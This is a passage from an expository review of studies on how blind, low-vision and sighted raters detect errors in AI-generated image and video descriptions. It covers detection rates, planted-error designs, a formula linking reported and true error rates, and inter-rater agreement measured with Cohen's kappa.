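*Are Large Vision-Language Models Ready to Guide Blind and Low-Vision Individuals?* (2025) turns BLV participants' preferences into guidelines that a larger number of sighted people apply. Using more raters reduces chance variation in the ratings, but it doesn't correct for an unrepresentative BLV sample. If those participants' preferences differed from those of BLV people generally, every sighted rater following the guidelines would reproduce the difference.

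### Differences among blind and low-vision readers

A single BLV average can also hide large differences within the group. In the 2022 study, 15 of the 16 participants had at most light perception or described themselves as nearly blind. *VideoA11y* (2025), which evaluates a system that generates video descriptions, had 40 BLV raters. Only six were completely blind, and the other 34 were legally blind, with visual acuity between 20/200 and 20/1000. A person with 20/200 vision has to be within 20 feet of something to see it as clearly as most people do from 200 feet.

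These 40 people rated the descriptions on accuracy and other qualities, and gave the system's descriptions higher marks than existing human ones. Some of them could probably see large objects and movements on the screen, which gave them some basis for judging accuracy. The six who were completely blind could check the descriptions only against the soundtrack, so their accuracy ratings can't be much more than ratings of plausibility. An average over all 40 mixes these two kinds of accuracy rating.

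The age at which someone lost their sight may matter too, particularly for the question about imagining the image. A person who went blind at 40 can picture a red roof from memory, while someone blind from birth can't, but may still want to know that the roof is red because other people will mention it. Kreiss and colleagues report how much their participants could see but not when they lost their sight, so their breakdown doesn't show whether people blind from birth answered differently from those who lost their sight later.

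The details readers want also depend on their purpose. Stangl and colleagues followed their 2020 interviews about different kinds of sources with another study in 2021. According to A11y Paradise, a website that summarises accessibility research, they presented 28 BLV people with five images in five scenarios, each combining a source with something the person wanted to learn, such as working conditions from a news site. According to Kreiss and colleagues' summary, people wanted some details in every scenario, including who was in the picture, their facial expressions and the type of place, but wanted others, such as hair colour, only in some. A sighted rater could learn from a checklist which details people always want, but would need to know the scenario to judge the rest.

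### Comparisons from 2026

Recent studies with BLV participants cover AI-written descriptions but don't repeat the 2022 comparison. In *Mind The Gap (MTG-AD)* (2026), seven BLV participants compared human-written and AI-written audio description, the spoken narration of what is happening on screen. They made 28 comparisons without knowing which version was which, and marginally preferred the human one. With so few comparisons, this preference could easily be due to chance. Preferences also varied a lot between participants and between genres, so a result for BLV viewers as a group might not hold for an individual viewer.

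*Beyond Being Accurate* (2026) compares BLV people's judgement with a sighted person's. Ten BLV makers, people who build or print objects, received descriptions of 3D models and made each model in clay. They rated how confident they were, and a sighted researcher assessed the replicas' structure and segments. Two makers rated their confidence at 7, the highest rating anyone gave, for both models they attempted, but the researcher gave all four of their replicas the lowest score, 1, for both structure and segments. Another maker rated their confidence at 2 for the second model and got a 6 for structure.

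Across the ten makers, confidence in the first model and the score for structure had a correlation of about −0.3, which is too weak in so small a group to be evidence of a real negative link. Still, it gives reason to doubt that a confident reader has understood the description correctly. Because clay modelling takes skill and only one person judged the replicas, some low scores may reflect poor modelling or harsh scoring. But a maker who confidently builds the wrong shape has had no sign of a mistake, and would presumably have rated the description well.

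## Which errors blind readers notice without the image

A person who can't see an image can still catch an error in its description if the error conflicts with the text around the image, their own knowledge, or what they can feel, hear or smell. If an app describes a box of 6 mg tablets as a bottle of eye drops, a blind person holding the box can feel that this is wrong. If the app gives the dose as 6 kg, they know that a tablet can't contain that much. But if it gives the dose as 8 mg, they can't detect the error by touch or from general knowledge.

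All of these checks compare a description with other information, so they measure its plausibility rather than its accuracy. The share of errors a reader catches therefore depends heavily on what the reader knows and what kinds of errors the model makes.

### Captions that did not fit their tweets

*Understanding Blind People's Experiences with Computer-Generated Captions of Social Media Images* (MacLeod, Bennett and colleagues, 2017) describes how six people with little or no light perception read 14 tweets with a screen reader. Each tweet had an image and a caption generated by Microsoft software. Six captions were mostly accurate, four were correct but left out something important, and four were completely wrong. The researchers told participants beforehand that an algorithm had written the captions and that some would be wrong.

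In one tweet, Hillary Clinton promised to prove wrong the people who think "our best days are behind us." The photo showed her walking onto a stage in front of a crowd. The caption, which began with a statement of low confidence, described a man doing a skateboard trick at night. One participant said this would make sense if the skateboarder were an older man. In another tweet, The New York Times asked why Italy isn't kinder to gay people. The picture showed two copies of Michelangelo's David, one with an arm around the other, but the caption described a person holding a tennis racquet. One participant guessed that the tennis player might be gay, and another expected the linked article to explain the racquet.

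These participants noticed the mismatch, but they made up a detail to explain it rather than conclude that the caption was wrong. That is a sensible way to read social media, where pictures often have only a loose or joking connection to the text, but it also leads readers to accept false captions.

Participants' accounts of their own caution did not reliably predict what they did. The participant who imagined an older skateboarder said she trusted the captions only 50% and normally asks her daughter about a picture before sharing it. Yet she said she would probably have retweeted Clinton's photo as a picture of a skateboarder, and imagined her friends asking why she was posting about politics. Another participant expected captions to be only slightly wrong. Before he learned what the picture in the New York Times tweet showed, he said he would understand if the racquet turned out to be a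 beach ball or a badminton racquet.

A study of six people is too small to estimate how often this happens. Current models would seldom mistake a politician on a stage for a skateboarder, but they can still misread a medication dose, and errors like that may be harder to catch because they aren't absurd.

### Wording that stresses the chance of error

MacLeod and colleagues then tested whether different wording would make people more sceptical. They recruited 100 people with visual impairments for an online experiment with ten tweets. Four captions fitted their tweets well, four fitted badly and two were in between. They randomly assigned each person to one of four wordings. One stressed the chance of being right ("There's an 80% chance that's a cat") and another the chance of being wrong ("There's a 20% chance I'm wrong, but I think that's a cat"). The other two did the same with words instead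 of percentages, such as "I'm really confident" or "There's a small chance I could be wrong".

Numbers and words worked about equally well, but stressing error made a difference:

| Average rating | Wording stressed being right | Wording stressed being wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in captions that fitted badly (1 to 3) | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| Help in understanding the image, captions that fitted badly (1 to 5) | 3.8 | 3.4 |
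| Help in understanding the image, captions that fitted well (1 to 5) | 3.8 | 4.0 |

All four captions that fitted badly were at least partly wrong, so the researchers recommend wording that stresses the chance of error. But the effects were small. Even with the warning, people rated these captions 3.4 for helpfulness, above the middle of the scale. The researchers also appear to have analysed each person's four ratings as if they came from four different people, which makes the results look more certain than they are. Trust in the captioning system as a whole averaged 3.9 out of 5 and did not differ significantly between the groups.

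The last row of the table shows a bigger problem. The warning made people rely more on captions that fitted the tweet well, and two of those four captions were also wrong. Under a tweet asking for wildlife photos, the software described two otters as a bear swimming. Under a supermarket's tweet about summer entertaining, it described pasta with pesto and basil as a plate of food with broccoli. The warning seems to have made people judge captions more by how well they fit the tweet, which helps them catch errors that clash with it, such as a skateboarder in a political tweet, but not plausible errors like the bear.

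A warning can also be unreliable if the confidence score behind it is wrong. The software gave a 98% chance that a photo of an alligator on a golf course showed a horse on a green field. The reader had better evidence than the software because the tweet mentioned a gator.

### How many errors people catch

The caption experiment measured trust, so it gives no detection rate, the share of errors that people recognise as errors. Hong and Kacorri (2024), in *Understanding How Blind Users Handle Object Recognition Errors*, measured one. They gave 12 blind and low-vision people 15 grocery products and a phone app that named the product in a photo. If the app was too unsure, it answered "Don't know" and the participant took another photo. Once it named a product, the participant said whether the name was right and how certain they were. Everyone went through the 15 products twice, for 30 trials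 each. The average participant's results were:

| | Participant accepted the name | Participant rejected the name |
|---|---|---|
| Name was correct | 21.83 | 0.83 |
| Name was wrong | 3.67 | 3.17 |

Hong and Kacorri report that participants identified 49% of the errors on average, which their abstract rounds to half. The 49% is the average of each person's own percentage, and pooling everyone's trials gives 3.17 out of 6.84, or 46%. Hong and Kacorri also report an average of 7.33 wrong names per person, slightly more than the table contains, which would lower the detection rate to 43%. "About half" is therefore reasonable but slightly high. The false alarm rate, the share of correct names that participants rejected, was only about 4%.

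People mostly caught errors they could detect by touch. One participant said it was easy to tell diced tomatoes from chicken broth because the broth is more liquid. Touch doesn't help with Coca-Cola and Diet Coke because the cans feel the same. Another participant had one can of apricot sparkling water and one of mango, and realised the app had made a mistake only when it called both apricot.

Participants had little idea how many errors they were missing. They were certain or very certain in 84% of the cases where they accepted a wrong name, almost as often as when they accepted a correct one (90%). Eight of the 12 disagreed that errors were hard to identify. Repeating the task didn't help, which is understandable, since nobody told them which errors they had missed. They caught 51% of the errors the first time and 46% the second, a difference that was not statistically significant.

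Individual detection rates varied widely around these averages, with a standard deviation of 32 percentage points, so some participants must have caught most errors and others very few. Four of the 12 were legally blind with some remaining sight, and at least one of them used that sight to check the names.

The test was in some ways easier than daily life. Participants held each product, knew which 15 products it could be, and had to judge every name. A person who photographs a street has nothing to touch, has no list of possible answers, and is not asked afterwards whether the description was right. The test was harder in another way, because people know their own cupboards better than a researcher's groceries. The app was also a simple classifier that gave one name per photo, and Hong and Kacorri suggest that errors may be harder to detect in the longer descriptions from tools such as Be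 My AI. The 49% figure therefore cannot be assumed to hold for descriptions from current models.

People generally miss errors when they can't compare the output with the original, so blindness itself does not explain the result. Hong and Kacorri cite an earlier study in which people missed more than half of speech recognition errors when they had no visual cues.

### Detailed answers and blurred photos

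Vision-language models write whole paragraphs, which give a reader more to check but also more reasons to believe the description. *Long-Form Answers to Visual Questions from Blind and Low Vision People* (Huh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) collected answers from experienced human describers and six models to 600 questions that blind and low-vision people had asked about their own photos. Twenty blind or low-vision people and 20 sighted people then evaluated a sample of the answers from the describers and two 2023 models, OpenAI's GPT-4V and Google's Gemini.

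BLV evaluators rated how likely each answer was to be correct. Their ratings averaged 0.84 out of 1 and were high for the describers and both models. Sighted evaluators who had the photo rated correctness itself and gave Gemini significantly lower scores than the others because its answers contained wrong information. The two groups answered different questions, but a developer who had only the BLV ratings would not have learned that Gemini was less accurate.

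In interviews, blind and low-vision evaluators said that extensive detail made an answer seem more correct and that expressions of uncertainty made it seem less so. GPT-4V and the human describers often mentioned that a photo was blurred. Gemini usually answered without mentioning blur, and evaluators trusted its answers even though they were short. A model can therefore lose trust by accurately reporting a photo's poor quality.

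Crowdworkers had marked 230 of the 600 questions as unanswerable, often because of photo quality. One person asked for the expiry date of a package of non-dairy cheese, but the photo was too blurred to read. GPT-4V and the human describer both declined to give a date, while Gemini answered "06 05 2023". This looks like an expiry date, so a reader who doesn't remember when they bought the cheese has no reason to doubt it.

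Gemini declined to answer only 14% of the 230 questions marked unanswerable. Some of its other answers may have been right rather than fabricated, since human describers managed to answer 99 of these questions. The average plausibility rating covers all question types, so it doesn't show whether blind and low-vision evaluators were more suspicious of answers to the questions marked unanswerable.

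### How people check descriptions

Outside experiments, blind people can also check a description instead of relying only on its text to decide whether to believe it. For *Misfitting With AI*, Alharbi, Lor and colleagues (2024) interviewed 26 people, all but one of them totally blind or with only light perception, about how they verify what AI tools tell them. Participants described four strategies: trying a tool out in familiar, low-risk situations, using other senses, asking sighted people, and comparing different apps or devices.

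Blind users can catch errors by testing a tool on something they already know. One interviewee used Be My AI in a bar they knew well, and it listed brands that the bar didn't sell. They concluded that the tool adds likely bottles to the ones it recognises. People also learn the typical mistakes of text recognition. They hear "dot corn" and understand "dot com", or hear "Heetos" and think of Cheetos, often without noticing the correction.

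Touch and hearing are good for identifying objects. One interviewee recognised a pack of corn on the cob by its cellophane after an app suggested it was an ice pop. Another could tell from the feel of the fabric that an app had wrongly described a lavender shirt as light blue. People can work out a shirt's colour by touch if they remember which of their shirts is made of that fabric.

Sometimes a person can test a description by acting on it. An interviewee asked Be My AI for the extension of their work phone, dialled it and reached the school counsellor. The wrong extension had sounded plausible, and the interviewee discovered the error only by calling.

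Some errors give a blind reader no clue that anything is wrong. The app Seeing AI, for example, read "10/01" on a work document as a deadline of October 1st instead of January 10th, and both are ordinary dates. Comparing apps doesn't always settle the question. When one interviewee photographed a room with two apps, one app identified an object as a clock and the other as a hat, so the interviewee still didn't know what it was.

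Readers who check a description against what they expect can also doubt a correct one. Be My AI described a vending machine in the staff room to a teacher. The teacher found this strange, having never come across one in a staff room, and asked a colleague, who confirmed it. Without someone to ask, the teacher might well have counted the correct description as an error.

The 15 blind and low-vision participants in *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions* (2025) have the same habits with newer tools: they retake photos, compare tools and ask other people. They rated the reliability of AI descriptions at 4.56 out of 7 on average, which suggests that they don't fully trust them.

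### When people check at all

Checking takes effort, so people don't check everything. Adnin and Das (2024), in *I look at it as the king of knowledge*, interviewed 19 blind users of generative AI and identified four factors that decide whether someone verifies an answer:

- the context of use, since people check more in medical, financial or professional matters than in personal ones
- the stakes within that context, which are higher for an allergen on a food label than for the amount of seasoning
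- how easily they can verify the answer
- how believable the answer is

These factors can conflict. The high stakes of a medicine dose are a reason to check it, but someone alone at home may have no easy way to do so, and "8 mg" is believable. Adnin and Das found that people may not check an answer when no sighted help is available, even if it seems slightly doubtful. They also found that some people who were otherwise sceptical of AI trusted Be My AI because its descriptions were so detailed and because they valued not having to ask a sighted person.

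Adnin and Das also gave participants a photo of a man walking a dog, along with Be My AI's description of it. The description called the animal a guide dog and a black Rottweiler, but the dog had no harness or other sign of being a guide dog. It also said the man held his white cane in his left hand and the leash in his right, when it was the other way around. Three participants doubted the breed, because Rottweilers seldom work as guide dogs. The two claims did conflict, but the participants couldn't tell from that which one was wrong. The researchers list "guide dog" as unsupported and report no mistake about the breed. When one participant asked the tool to prove that the animal was a guide dog, it replied that it had assumed this from the white cane.

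The swapped hands were plausible because people can hold a cane in either hand. One participant wrongly suggested that the photo had been flipped during uploading. Participants often blamed their own photos or questions for bad answers. This makes user feedback even less complete, because people who think they took a bad photo have no reason to report a fault in the model.

### Blind people as skilled evaluators

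Some accessibility researchers object to treating blind people mainly as victims of errors they can't detect. Alharbi and colleagues draw on the disability scholar Rosemarie Garland-Thomson, who uses "misfitting" for the clash between a person's body and a world built for other bodies. For example, a wheelchair user misfits in a building that has stairs but no lift. Garland-Thomson argues that people who repeatedly misfit develop expertise and resourcefulness that others lack.

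On this view, computer vision fits sighted people because developers have mostly trained it on photos that sighted people took. Blind users have had to learn how it fails, and Alharbi and colleagues call the resulting skills "disabled ways of knowing". They regard verification as skilled intellectual work that is essential to blind people's access to visual information. They also reject the idea that sight, or an AI system that imitates it, provides objective truth. As one of their interviewees put it, seeing is a form of interpreting, and presenting an app as seeing for a blind person hides this. The researchers want developers to support the checks blind people already make and to pay blind people to help audit these systems.

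When BLV users miss errors or trust a tool too much, *Beyond Being Accurate* blames systems that offer no accessible way to detect errors, not the users' judgement.

The claim that blind readers are skilled at noticing errors is largely convincing. A sighted stranger with the photo from the bar could not have said which brands the bar stocks. Another interviewee knew Seeing AI was wrong when it described the picture on their T-shirt as an animal, because it showed an Apsara, a dancer from Cambodian culture. A sighted rater unfamiliar with the figure might have been unsure what the picture showed. In Hong and Kacorri's study, participants rejected an average of four names each, and about 79% of those names were wrong. Developers should take errors reported by blind evaluators seriously.

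Interviews and surveys can only record errors that people eventually discovered. As one participant in Hong and Kacorri's study said, "If it's wrong, I wouldn't know." Blind readers can therefore be skilled at checking descriptions and still miss most of the errors that leave no clue.

### Measuring detection with planted errors

To measure a detection rate, a researcher has to know which descriptions are wrong. Hong and Kacorri waited for the app to make mistakes and then compared every photo with its label by hand. In a planted-error design, the researcher takes descriptions already checked against their images and introduces errors into some of them. Participants then judge all the descriptions. The detection rate is the share of altered descriptions they reject, and the false alarm rate is the share of unaltered ones they reject.

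The unaltered descriptions are essential because a participant who rejected every description would have a perfect detection rate. Only false alarms on the unaltered descriptions would show that the participant wasn't telling accurate descriptions from inaccurate ones.

The detection rate depends heavily on which errors the researcher plants. Readers would notice nearly every change from "6 mg" to "6 kg", but they might notice almost no changes from "6 mg" to "8 mg". Planting equal numbers of both would give an overall rate of about 50%, which describes neither kind. It is better to report separate rates for errors that conflict with the context and errors that don't, and to copy the mistakes that the model under test makes. The researcher also needs enough errors of each kind. If participants catch 10 of 20, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 28% to 72%, and it is wider still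 if the same few people supply all the judgements.

People are also more alert than usual during a test. Suppose participants catch half of the plausible errors when a researcher asks them to judge every description, but check only 60% of descriptions at home. If errors are equally common in the descriptions they check and those they don't, they would catch 0.6 × 0.5, or 30%, of the errors at home.

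Planted errors carry some risk because a participant may remember a false description as true. After the interviews, MacLeod and colleagues told their six interview participants about some of the completely wrong captions, and they offered the online participants a link to accurate descriptions. A study of medicine labels should use sample boxes that nobody takes tablets from, and tell each participant at the end exactly what was false.

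### Why a worse system can look better

When developers count the errors that blind users report, they get a mixture of noticed errors and false alarms. Let e be the true error rate, d the detection rate and f the false alarm rate, and assume that people report everything they believe to be wrong. Of all descriptions, a share e is wrong, and people notice a share d of those. The remaining share, 1 − e, is correct, and people wrongly reject a share f of those. The reported error rate r is therefore

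r = e × d + (1 − e) × f

In Hong and Kacorri's study, the AI was wrong about 24% of the time. Participants noticed about 43% of all errors (an average of 7.33) and mistook about 4% of correct outputs for errors. They would therefore report an error rate of about 13%, little more than half the true rate.

An underestimate would do no harm in a comparison if it were equally large for every system. But detection rates depend on the kind of errors a system makes. Suppose system A often makes absurd mistakes, while system B writes fluently and its mistakes usually fit the context. Leaving false alarms aside for the moment, these invented figures show what happens:

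| Per 100 descriptions | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong descriptions | 20 | 25 |
| Share of errors that readers notice | 50% | 20% |
| Errors that readers report | 10 | 5 |
| Errors that readers believe | 10 | 20 |

System B makes more errors than system A, but its reported error rate is half as high. It is also more dangerous than the true error rates suggest, because its users believe twice as many false descriptions as system A's users do. A false alarm rate of 4% for both systems would raise the reported rates to 13.2% for system A and 8% for system B, so system B would still look better.

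A smaller gap in detection rates can also make the ranking wrong. If there are no false alarms, system B looks better once readers notice fewer than 40% of its 25 errors, because they then report fewer than the 10 reported for system A. A drop in detection from 50% to just under 40% is enough, and a study with a dozen participants could easily miss a difference that small.

The same thing can happen when a developer updates a single system. Suppose it makes 20 errors per 100 descriptions, and readers catch all 10 that are absurd but none of the 10 that are plausible. An update that removes 8 of the absurd errors cuts complaints by 80%, from 10 to 2, but total errors by only 40%, from 20 to 12. Users would reasonably conclude that the system had become very reliable, and might check it less often.

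If a planted-error test has measured d and f, a developer can work backwards to the true error rate:

e = (r − f) / (d − f)

For system B without false alarms, this gives 5% divided by 20%, which is the correct error rate of 25%. A developer who used system A's detection rate of 50% would get 10%, so each system needs its own test. The correction is also less precise when readers detect few of the errors. If system B's detection rate could be anywhere from 15% to 25%, its true error rate could be anywhere from 33% to 20%. If readers reject wrong and correct descriptions equally often, d equals f, so the formula divides by zero and their reports contain no information about accuracy.

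## Which errors sighted raters catch and which they miss

Developers usually measure the accuracy of image descriptions by treating a sighted person's judgment as the truth. This works well for the brand name on a can, less well for the angle of a fold in a video or a photo too blurred to read, and not at all for claims that a picture can't settle, such as a stranger's gender.

### Checking a description claim by claim

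Suppose a model describes the medicine box like this: "A white box of 8 mg tablets lies on a wooden table next to a pair of glasses. The label says to take one tablet a day." The description makes at least six claims, about the colour of the box, its contents, the strength, the table, the glasses and the instructions. A careful rater reads the first claim, checks in the photo whether the box is white, and returns to the text for the next. To check the strength, they have to find the small print and read the digit.

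*Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?* (2026) is a benchmark for errors in the output of vision-language models. Annotators classify the error in a highlighted piece of text, such as a red bus where there is no bus, or "SHOP" for "STOP". Under its rules, an error counts as misread text only if the text is visible in the image, so "8 mg" is a fabrication if the photo shows a side of the medicine box with no strength on it.

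A rater who highlights errors in a description's text can catch fabrications and misreadings, but this procedure doesn't cover omissions because an omitted detail has no words to highlight.

### Product photos that people recognise and models don't

The strongest evidence for sighted raters comes from a study in which Garg and colleagues tested four models on product photos from VizWiz, a collection of pictures that blind people took with their phones. Four researchers from an all-sighted team annotated the photos, and the low-quality ones alone took more than three months. One researcher wrote down the product, brand and variety in each photo, and a second checked the entry. The four then marked 7,436 captions as right or wrong without knowing which model had written each one.

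Every photo in the final set therefore shows a product that sighted people could name. The models often could not, and their error rates depended on what was wrong with the photo:

| Fault in the photo | Photos | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 3.2 90B | Molmo 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 729 | 1.5% | 4.3% | 13.9% | 13.2% |
| Rotation only | 55 | 10.9% | 12.7% | 29.1% | 65.5% |
| Framing only | 250 | 16.4% | 23.6% | 44.4% | 50.4% |
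| Blur only | 143 | 21.7% | 21.0% | 50.3% | 48.3% |
| Framing and rotation | 146 | 22.6% | 29.5% | 52.7% | 71.9% |
| Blur and framing | 242 | 28.9% | 32.2% | 63.6% | 64.5% |
| Blur and rotation | 75 | 42.7% | 33.3% | 64.0% | 81.3% |
| All three | 132 | 36.4% | 34.8% | 72.7% | 84.1% |

Rotated photos are easy for people, who can turn them, but Molmo got them wrong roughly two-thirds of the time. Many of the wrong captions were believable. Given a blurred photo of a can of light red kidney beans, Gemini described sliced strawberries in syrup, Llama described tomato soup, and Molmo described turkey chili. A sighted rater who can read the label would reject all three.

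Survey respondents described the consequences of such errors. An app recognised one person's lotion but got the variety wrong, and the lotion left white marks on their skin that they didn't know about until someone told them. Another respondent's app mistook canned pears for peaches, to which the respondent's husband is very allergic. When safety mattered most, 46 of the 86 respondents leaned towards sighted help over AI. Yet more than half said they checked product captions with a sighted person "rarely" or less often.

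Sighted raters can also see why a caption went wrong. Only six respondents were very or extremely confident that they knew what was wrong with a rejected photo. One explained that many users have been blind since birth and that "how to deal with photos completely escapes us". A sighted rater can see at once that half the brand name is outside the frame, and such a flaw can determine whether a model recognises the product. All four models failed on a blurred, rotated photo of a Mucinex box with half of the "M" cut off, but three recognised the box in a nearly identical photo that showed the whole letter.

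However, the study's design favours people over models. The researchers cut 1,696 low-quality photos to 1,130 by dropping those whose product they couldn't identify or agree on, so the results exclude any photo that a model recognised and they didn't. The researchers could also consult crowdworkers' captions and each other. A rater paid by the photo would probably recognise fewer products. Garg and colleagues had first tried to use the crowdworkers' captions as the answer key, but gave up because the captions didn't consistently name the product correctly.

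### Photos that don't settle the question

Some photos don't contain the information needed to judge a description. Garg and colleagues cite an analysis of 265 VizWiz photos of medication packaging that found only 46% were legible. When the packaging is illegible, a sighted rater may be no better able than a blind one to tell whether the dose is 6 mg or 8 mg.

For *VizWiz Grand Challenge* (2018), researchers collected ten answers from sighted crowdworkers to each of 31,173 questions that blind people had asked about their photos. Workers could reply "Unsuitable Image" if the photo was too poor, or "Unanswerable" if it didn't show the answer. The ten answers often differed. To find out why, Bhattacharya, Li and Gurari (2019), in *Why Does a Visual Question Have Different Answers?*, showed other crowdworkers 29,921 of these questions with their answers, along with 15,034 questions that sighted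 people had written about ordinary photos. For each question, five workers chose one or more of nine possible reasons for the differences.

Poor image quality played a part in 23.8% of the blind people's questions and 2.6% of the others, counting a reason when at least two workers chose it. Another of the nine reasons was that the photo was good but didn't show the answer, so some people guessed.

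The most common reasons for differing answers had little to do with eyesight. Across both sets of questions, 81.3% were ambiguous, 72.9% had answers at different levels of detail, such as "plane" and "Boeing", and 68.3% had synonymous answers. When asked what a photo of a shop showed, people answered "store", "shopping area" and "shopping cart". Two raters who disagree about a description may likewise both see the image correctly but differ over what the words cover.

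A rating form needs a "cannot tell from this photo" option. If a digit on a medicine label is unreadable in the photo and the only options are "right" and "wrong", the rater has to guess, and may well see an 8 because the description includes one. With the extra option, the developer can count "8 mg" as unsupported, because the model had no good basis for stating that dose even if it is correct.

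One person's "cannot tell" shouldn't be treated as final. Huh and colleagues found that experienced describers can answer many questions that crowdworkers have marked unanswerable. Garg and colleagues say that crowdworkers have limited time for each task and tend to move on quickly from difficult ones.

Bhattacharya and colleagues' results suggest that carelessness causes little disagreement, since workers blamed spam for disagreement on only about 1.1% of questions. But they defined spam as an inadequate answer to a simple question, so this figure excludes people who give up too soon on a hard photo. Carelessness also varies between studies. Kreiss and colleagues, for example, had to exclude more than half of their crowdworkers.

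### Small errors in long descriptions

Sighted people also miss errors that are plainly visible. For *How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?*, Do, Mirani and colleagues (2026) recruited 30 people with no experience of audio description. Participants received guidelines and an hour of recordings of a professional at work, then each described five videos of about two minutes, one from scratch and four by editing an AI draft. Two of the drafts came from a minimal prompt, and two came from a system that followed professional guidelines and considered the context.

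Participants corrected a draft that described a sheet of origami paper as folded diagonally when the fold was horizontal. But only one of 13 editors corrected the same draft's instruction to turn the paper 45 degrees, when the video showed a 90-degree turn. The draft for a video about neurons gave the wrong position for a circle that someone draws on a diagram. Only two of 15 editors changed that sentence, and one of them just deleted the word "center".

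These rates don't apply to error detection in general, because participants were asked to improve a description, not to search it for errors, and the researchers chose these examples because most editors had missed them. People asked directly whether the turn is 45 degrees would surely do better. Still, every participant could see the video, and a blind viewer who followed the uncorrected instructions would fold the paper wrongly.

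Part of the difficulty is in reading, since annotators also miss errors when there is no image to check. *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025) examined errors in text summaries and found that earlier annotators had often overlooked them. After a language model suggested further candidates and people reviewed them, the number of known errors rose from 1,627 to 2,131, so about 24% of the errors on the final list had been missing before that step.

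Judging one sentence at a time probably helps raters catch errors. *HalDec-Bench* (2025), a test of tools that detect errors in captions, rechecked 539 sentence labels for 100 images and found 97% of them correct, which leaves about 16 wrong. If 80 of the sentences had contained errors and all 16 wrong labels were misses, the annotators would have missed 20% of the errors. Longer descriptions also leave more room for mistakes. If each label independently has a 97% chance of being correct, a five-sentence description has only an 86% chance of having every label correct.

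### Omissions and AI drafts

A rater who doesn't know what the reader needed can easily miss an omission. One survey respondent's app, for example, would identify a package only as meat, without specifying whether it held pork chops or neck bones. Garg and colleagues addressed this by first asking blind and low-vision people what they wanted to know. Respondents wanted brands and varieties, so a caption that left out either counted as wrong. A caption that identified a box of Chewy Lemonhead & Friends as "Lemon Head" candy failed, although a rater who didn't know these requirements would probably have accepted it. Respondents also wanted expiry dates and ingredients, but the researchers left these out because they couldn't record them consistently from the photos.

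Starting from an existing description can make an omission harder to notice. In one of the cooking videos used by Do and colleagues, the words "1/2 tsp baking powder" appear prominently on the screen, but both AI drafts left them out. Fourteen of the 16 participants who wrote their own description included the baking powder, compared with 5 of the 8 who edited the better draft and 1 of the 6 who edited the worse one. The difference between writing from scratch and editing the better draft could be due to chance, but the difference between writing from scratch and editing the worse draft is too large for that. The researchers suggest that people editing the worse draft had so much to fix that they overlooked what was missing.

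Editors also tend to keep a draft's wording, an effect known as anchoring. One participant added a missing action to a description of the film *Tangled* but kept calling Rapunzel "the woman", as the draft did. Another preferred to work without a draft to avoid "bias for observation".

In an earlier study, *Designing Tools for High-Quality Alt Text Authoring* (Mack, Cutrell and colleagues, 2021), 12 sighted people wrote alt text for pictures in their own slides. Their alt text was significantly worse when they started from an automatic description than from an empty box, and some seemed to treat the automatic text as a "gold standard". Captioning software at the time might describe the Taj Mahal only as a building.

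Newer models write much better drafts. In *How University Disability Services Professionals Write Image Descriptions for HCI Figures*, Raees, Iwamoto and colleagues (2026) asked 12 university staff to write alt text for figures from research papers, first alone and then with ChatGPT. Eleven experts in the papers' field rated the texts written with ChatGPT higher overall. Practice may have contributed, since everyone used ChatGPT second.

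But the staff did little checking. In about 65% of their interactions with ChatGPT, they only asked it to write the text, and in less than 10% they tried to improve the result. Those who knew little about the field tended to accept the text as written. A good draft can therefore raise the average quality of descriptions while its remaining errors go unnoticed.

None of these studies tested people whose only task was to rate. But a rater who reads the description first is like an editor with a draft, because the text directs their attention to what it mentions. Do and colleagues suggest that editing tools could hold back the draft until the person has watched the video once. Raters could likewise look at the photo and note what matters in it before they read the description. This takes longer, but it lets them compare the description with their own observations.

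### Race, gender and disability

Raters can't check some claims about people by looking at a photo. They can see that a man has dark skin and carries a white cane, but not how he describes his race, whether he identifies as a man, or how much he can see.

Cynthia Bennett and colleagues studied image descriptions of race, gender and disability in 2021. As Mack, Cutrell and colleagues summarise the research, people want descriptions to mention these identities, but only if the writer knows how the person in the photo identifies. Otherwise the advice is to describe appearance, for example "uses a cane" or "person with dark skin" rather than "a disabled, black man". A sighted rater can check the descriptions of appearance against the photo, but to check the identity terms they would need outside information, such as the person's own profile or caption. A blind reader who knows the person may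 be better able to judge those terms.

Models readily describe things an image doesn't show. Panda, Yadav and Malviya (2026), in *Auditing Disability Representation in Vision-Language Models*, asked 15 models to describe the person in each of 200 AI-generated pictures, and then to do so again "considering they may have" one of nine types of disability. A language model compared each pair of descriptions and flagged unsupported inferences in the second. It flagged them in 94.3% of pairs for Google's Gemma-3-4B, 40.9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 39.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5. GPT-4o's rate was 2.7%, but it wholly or partly declined to describe the person in 41.7% of pairs.

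One model was told that a woman in a headset might have a speech impairment, and its output included the possibility that she was using the headset because of a hearing or speech difficulty. A sighted rater can confirm the headset but not the reason for it, and here there is no actual reason because the woman doesn't exist.

These rates are weak evidence about ordinary descriptions, because the researchers put the disability into the prompt. The problem also seems fairly easy to reduce. When the prompt asked for a factual, neutral description without assumptions, Claude Haiku 4.5's rate fell to 4.0% and Gemma's to 31.9%.

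Sighted raters may well approve a wrong guess about identity because they rely on the same cues as the model. For example, if the model describes a woman with short hair and a suit as "a man", a rater may mark that as correct because of the hair and suit. A second rater who agrees based on the same cues adds no evidence. Rating instructions should therefore require raters to mark claims about identity as unsupported unless the accompanying text settles them, however much weight the developer later gives the error.

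### What agreement between raters measures

Researchers commonly support their ratings by reporting how often raters agree. Simple percentages can mislead, because two people who mark nearly everything as right will agree most of the time even if they never look at the image. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Suppose two raters each judge the same 100 claims:

| | Rater B: right | Rater B: wrong |
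|---|---|---|
| Rater A: right | 85 | 5 |
| Rater A: wrong | 5 | 5 |

They agree on 85 + 5 = 90 claims, so the observed agreement, pₒ, is 0.90. Each rater marks 90% of claims as right and 10% as wrong. If they did so at random, they would both say "right" 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time and both say "wrong" 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time. The agreement expected by chance, pₑ, is therefore 0.82. Kappa is the share of the remaining possible agreement that the raters achieve:

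κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The raters agreed 90% of the time, but their kappa was only 0.44 because they agreed on just five of the 15 claims that at least one of them marked as wrong.

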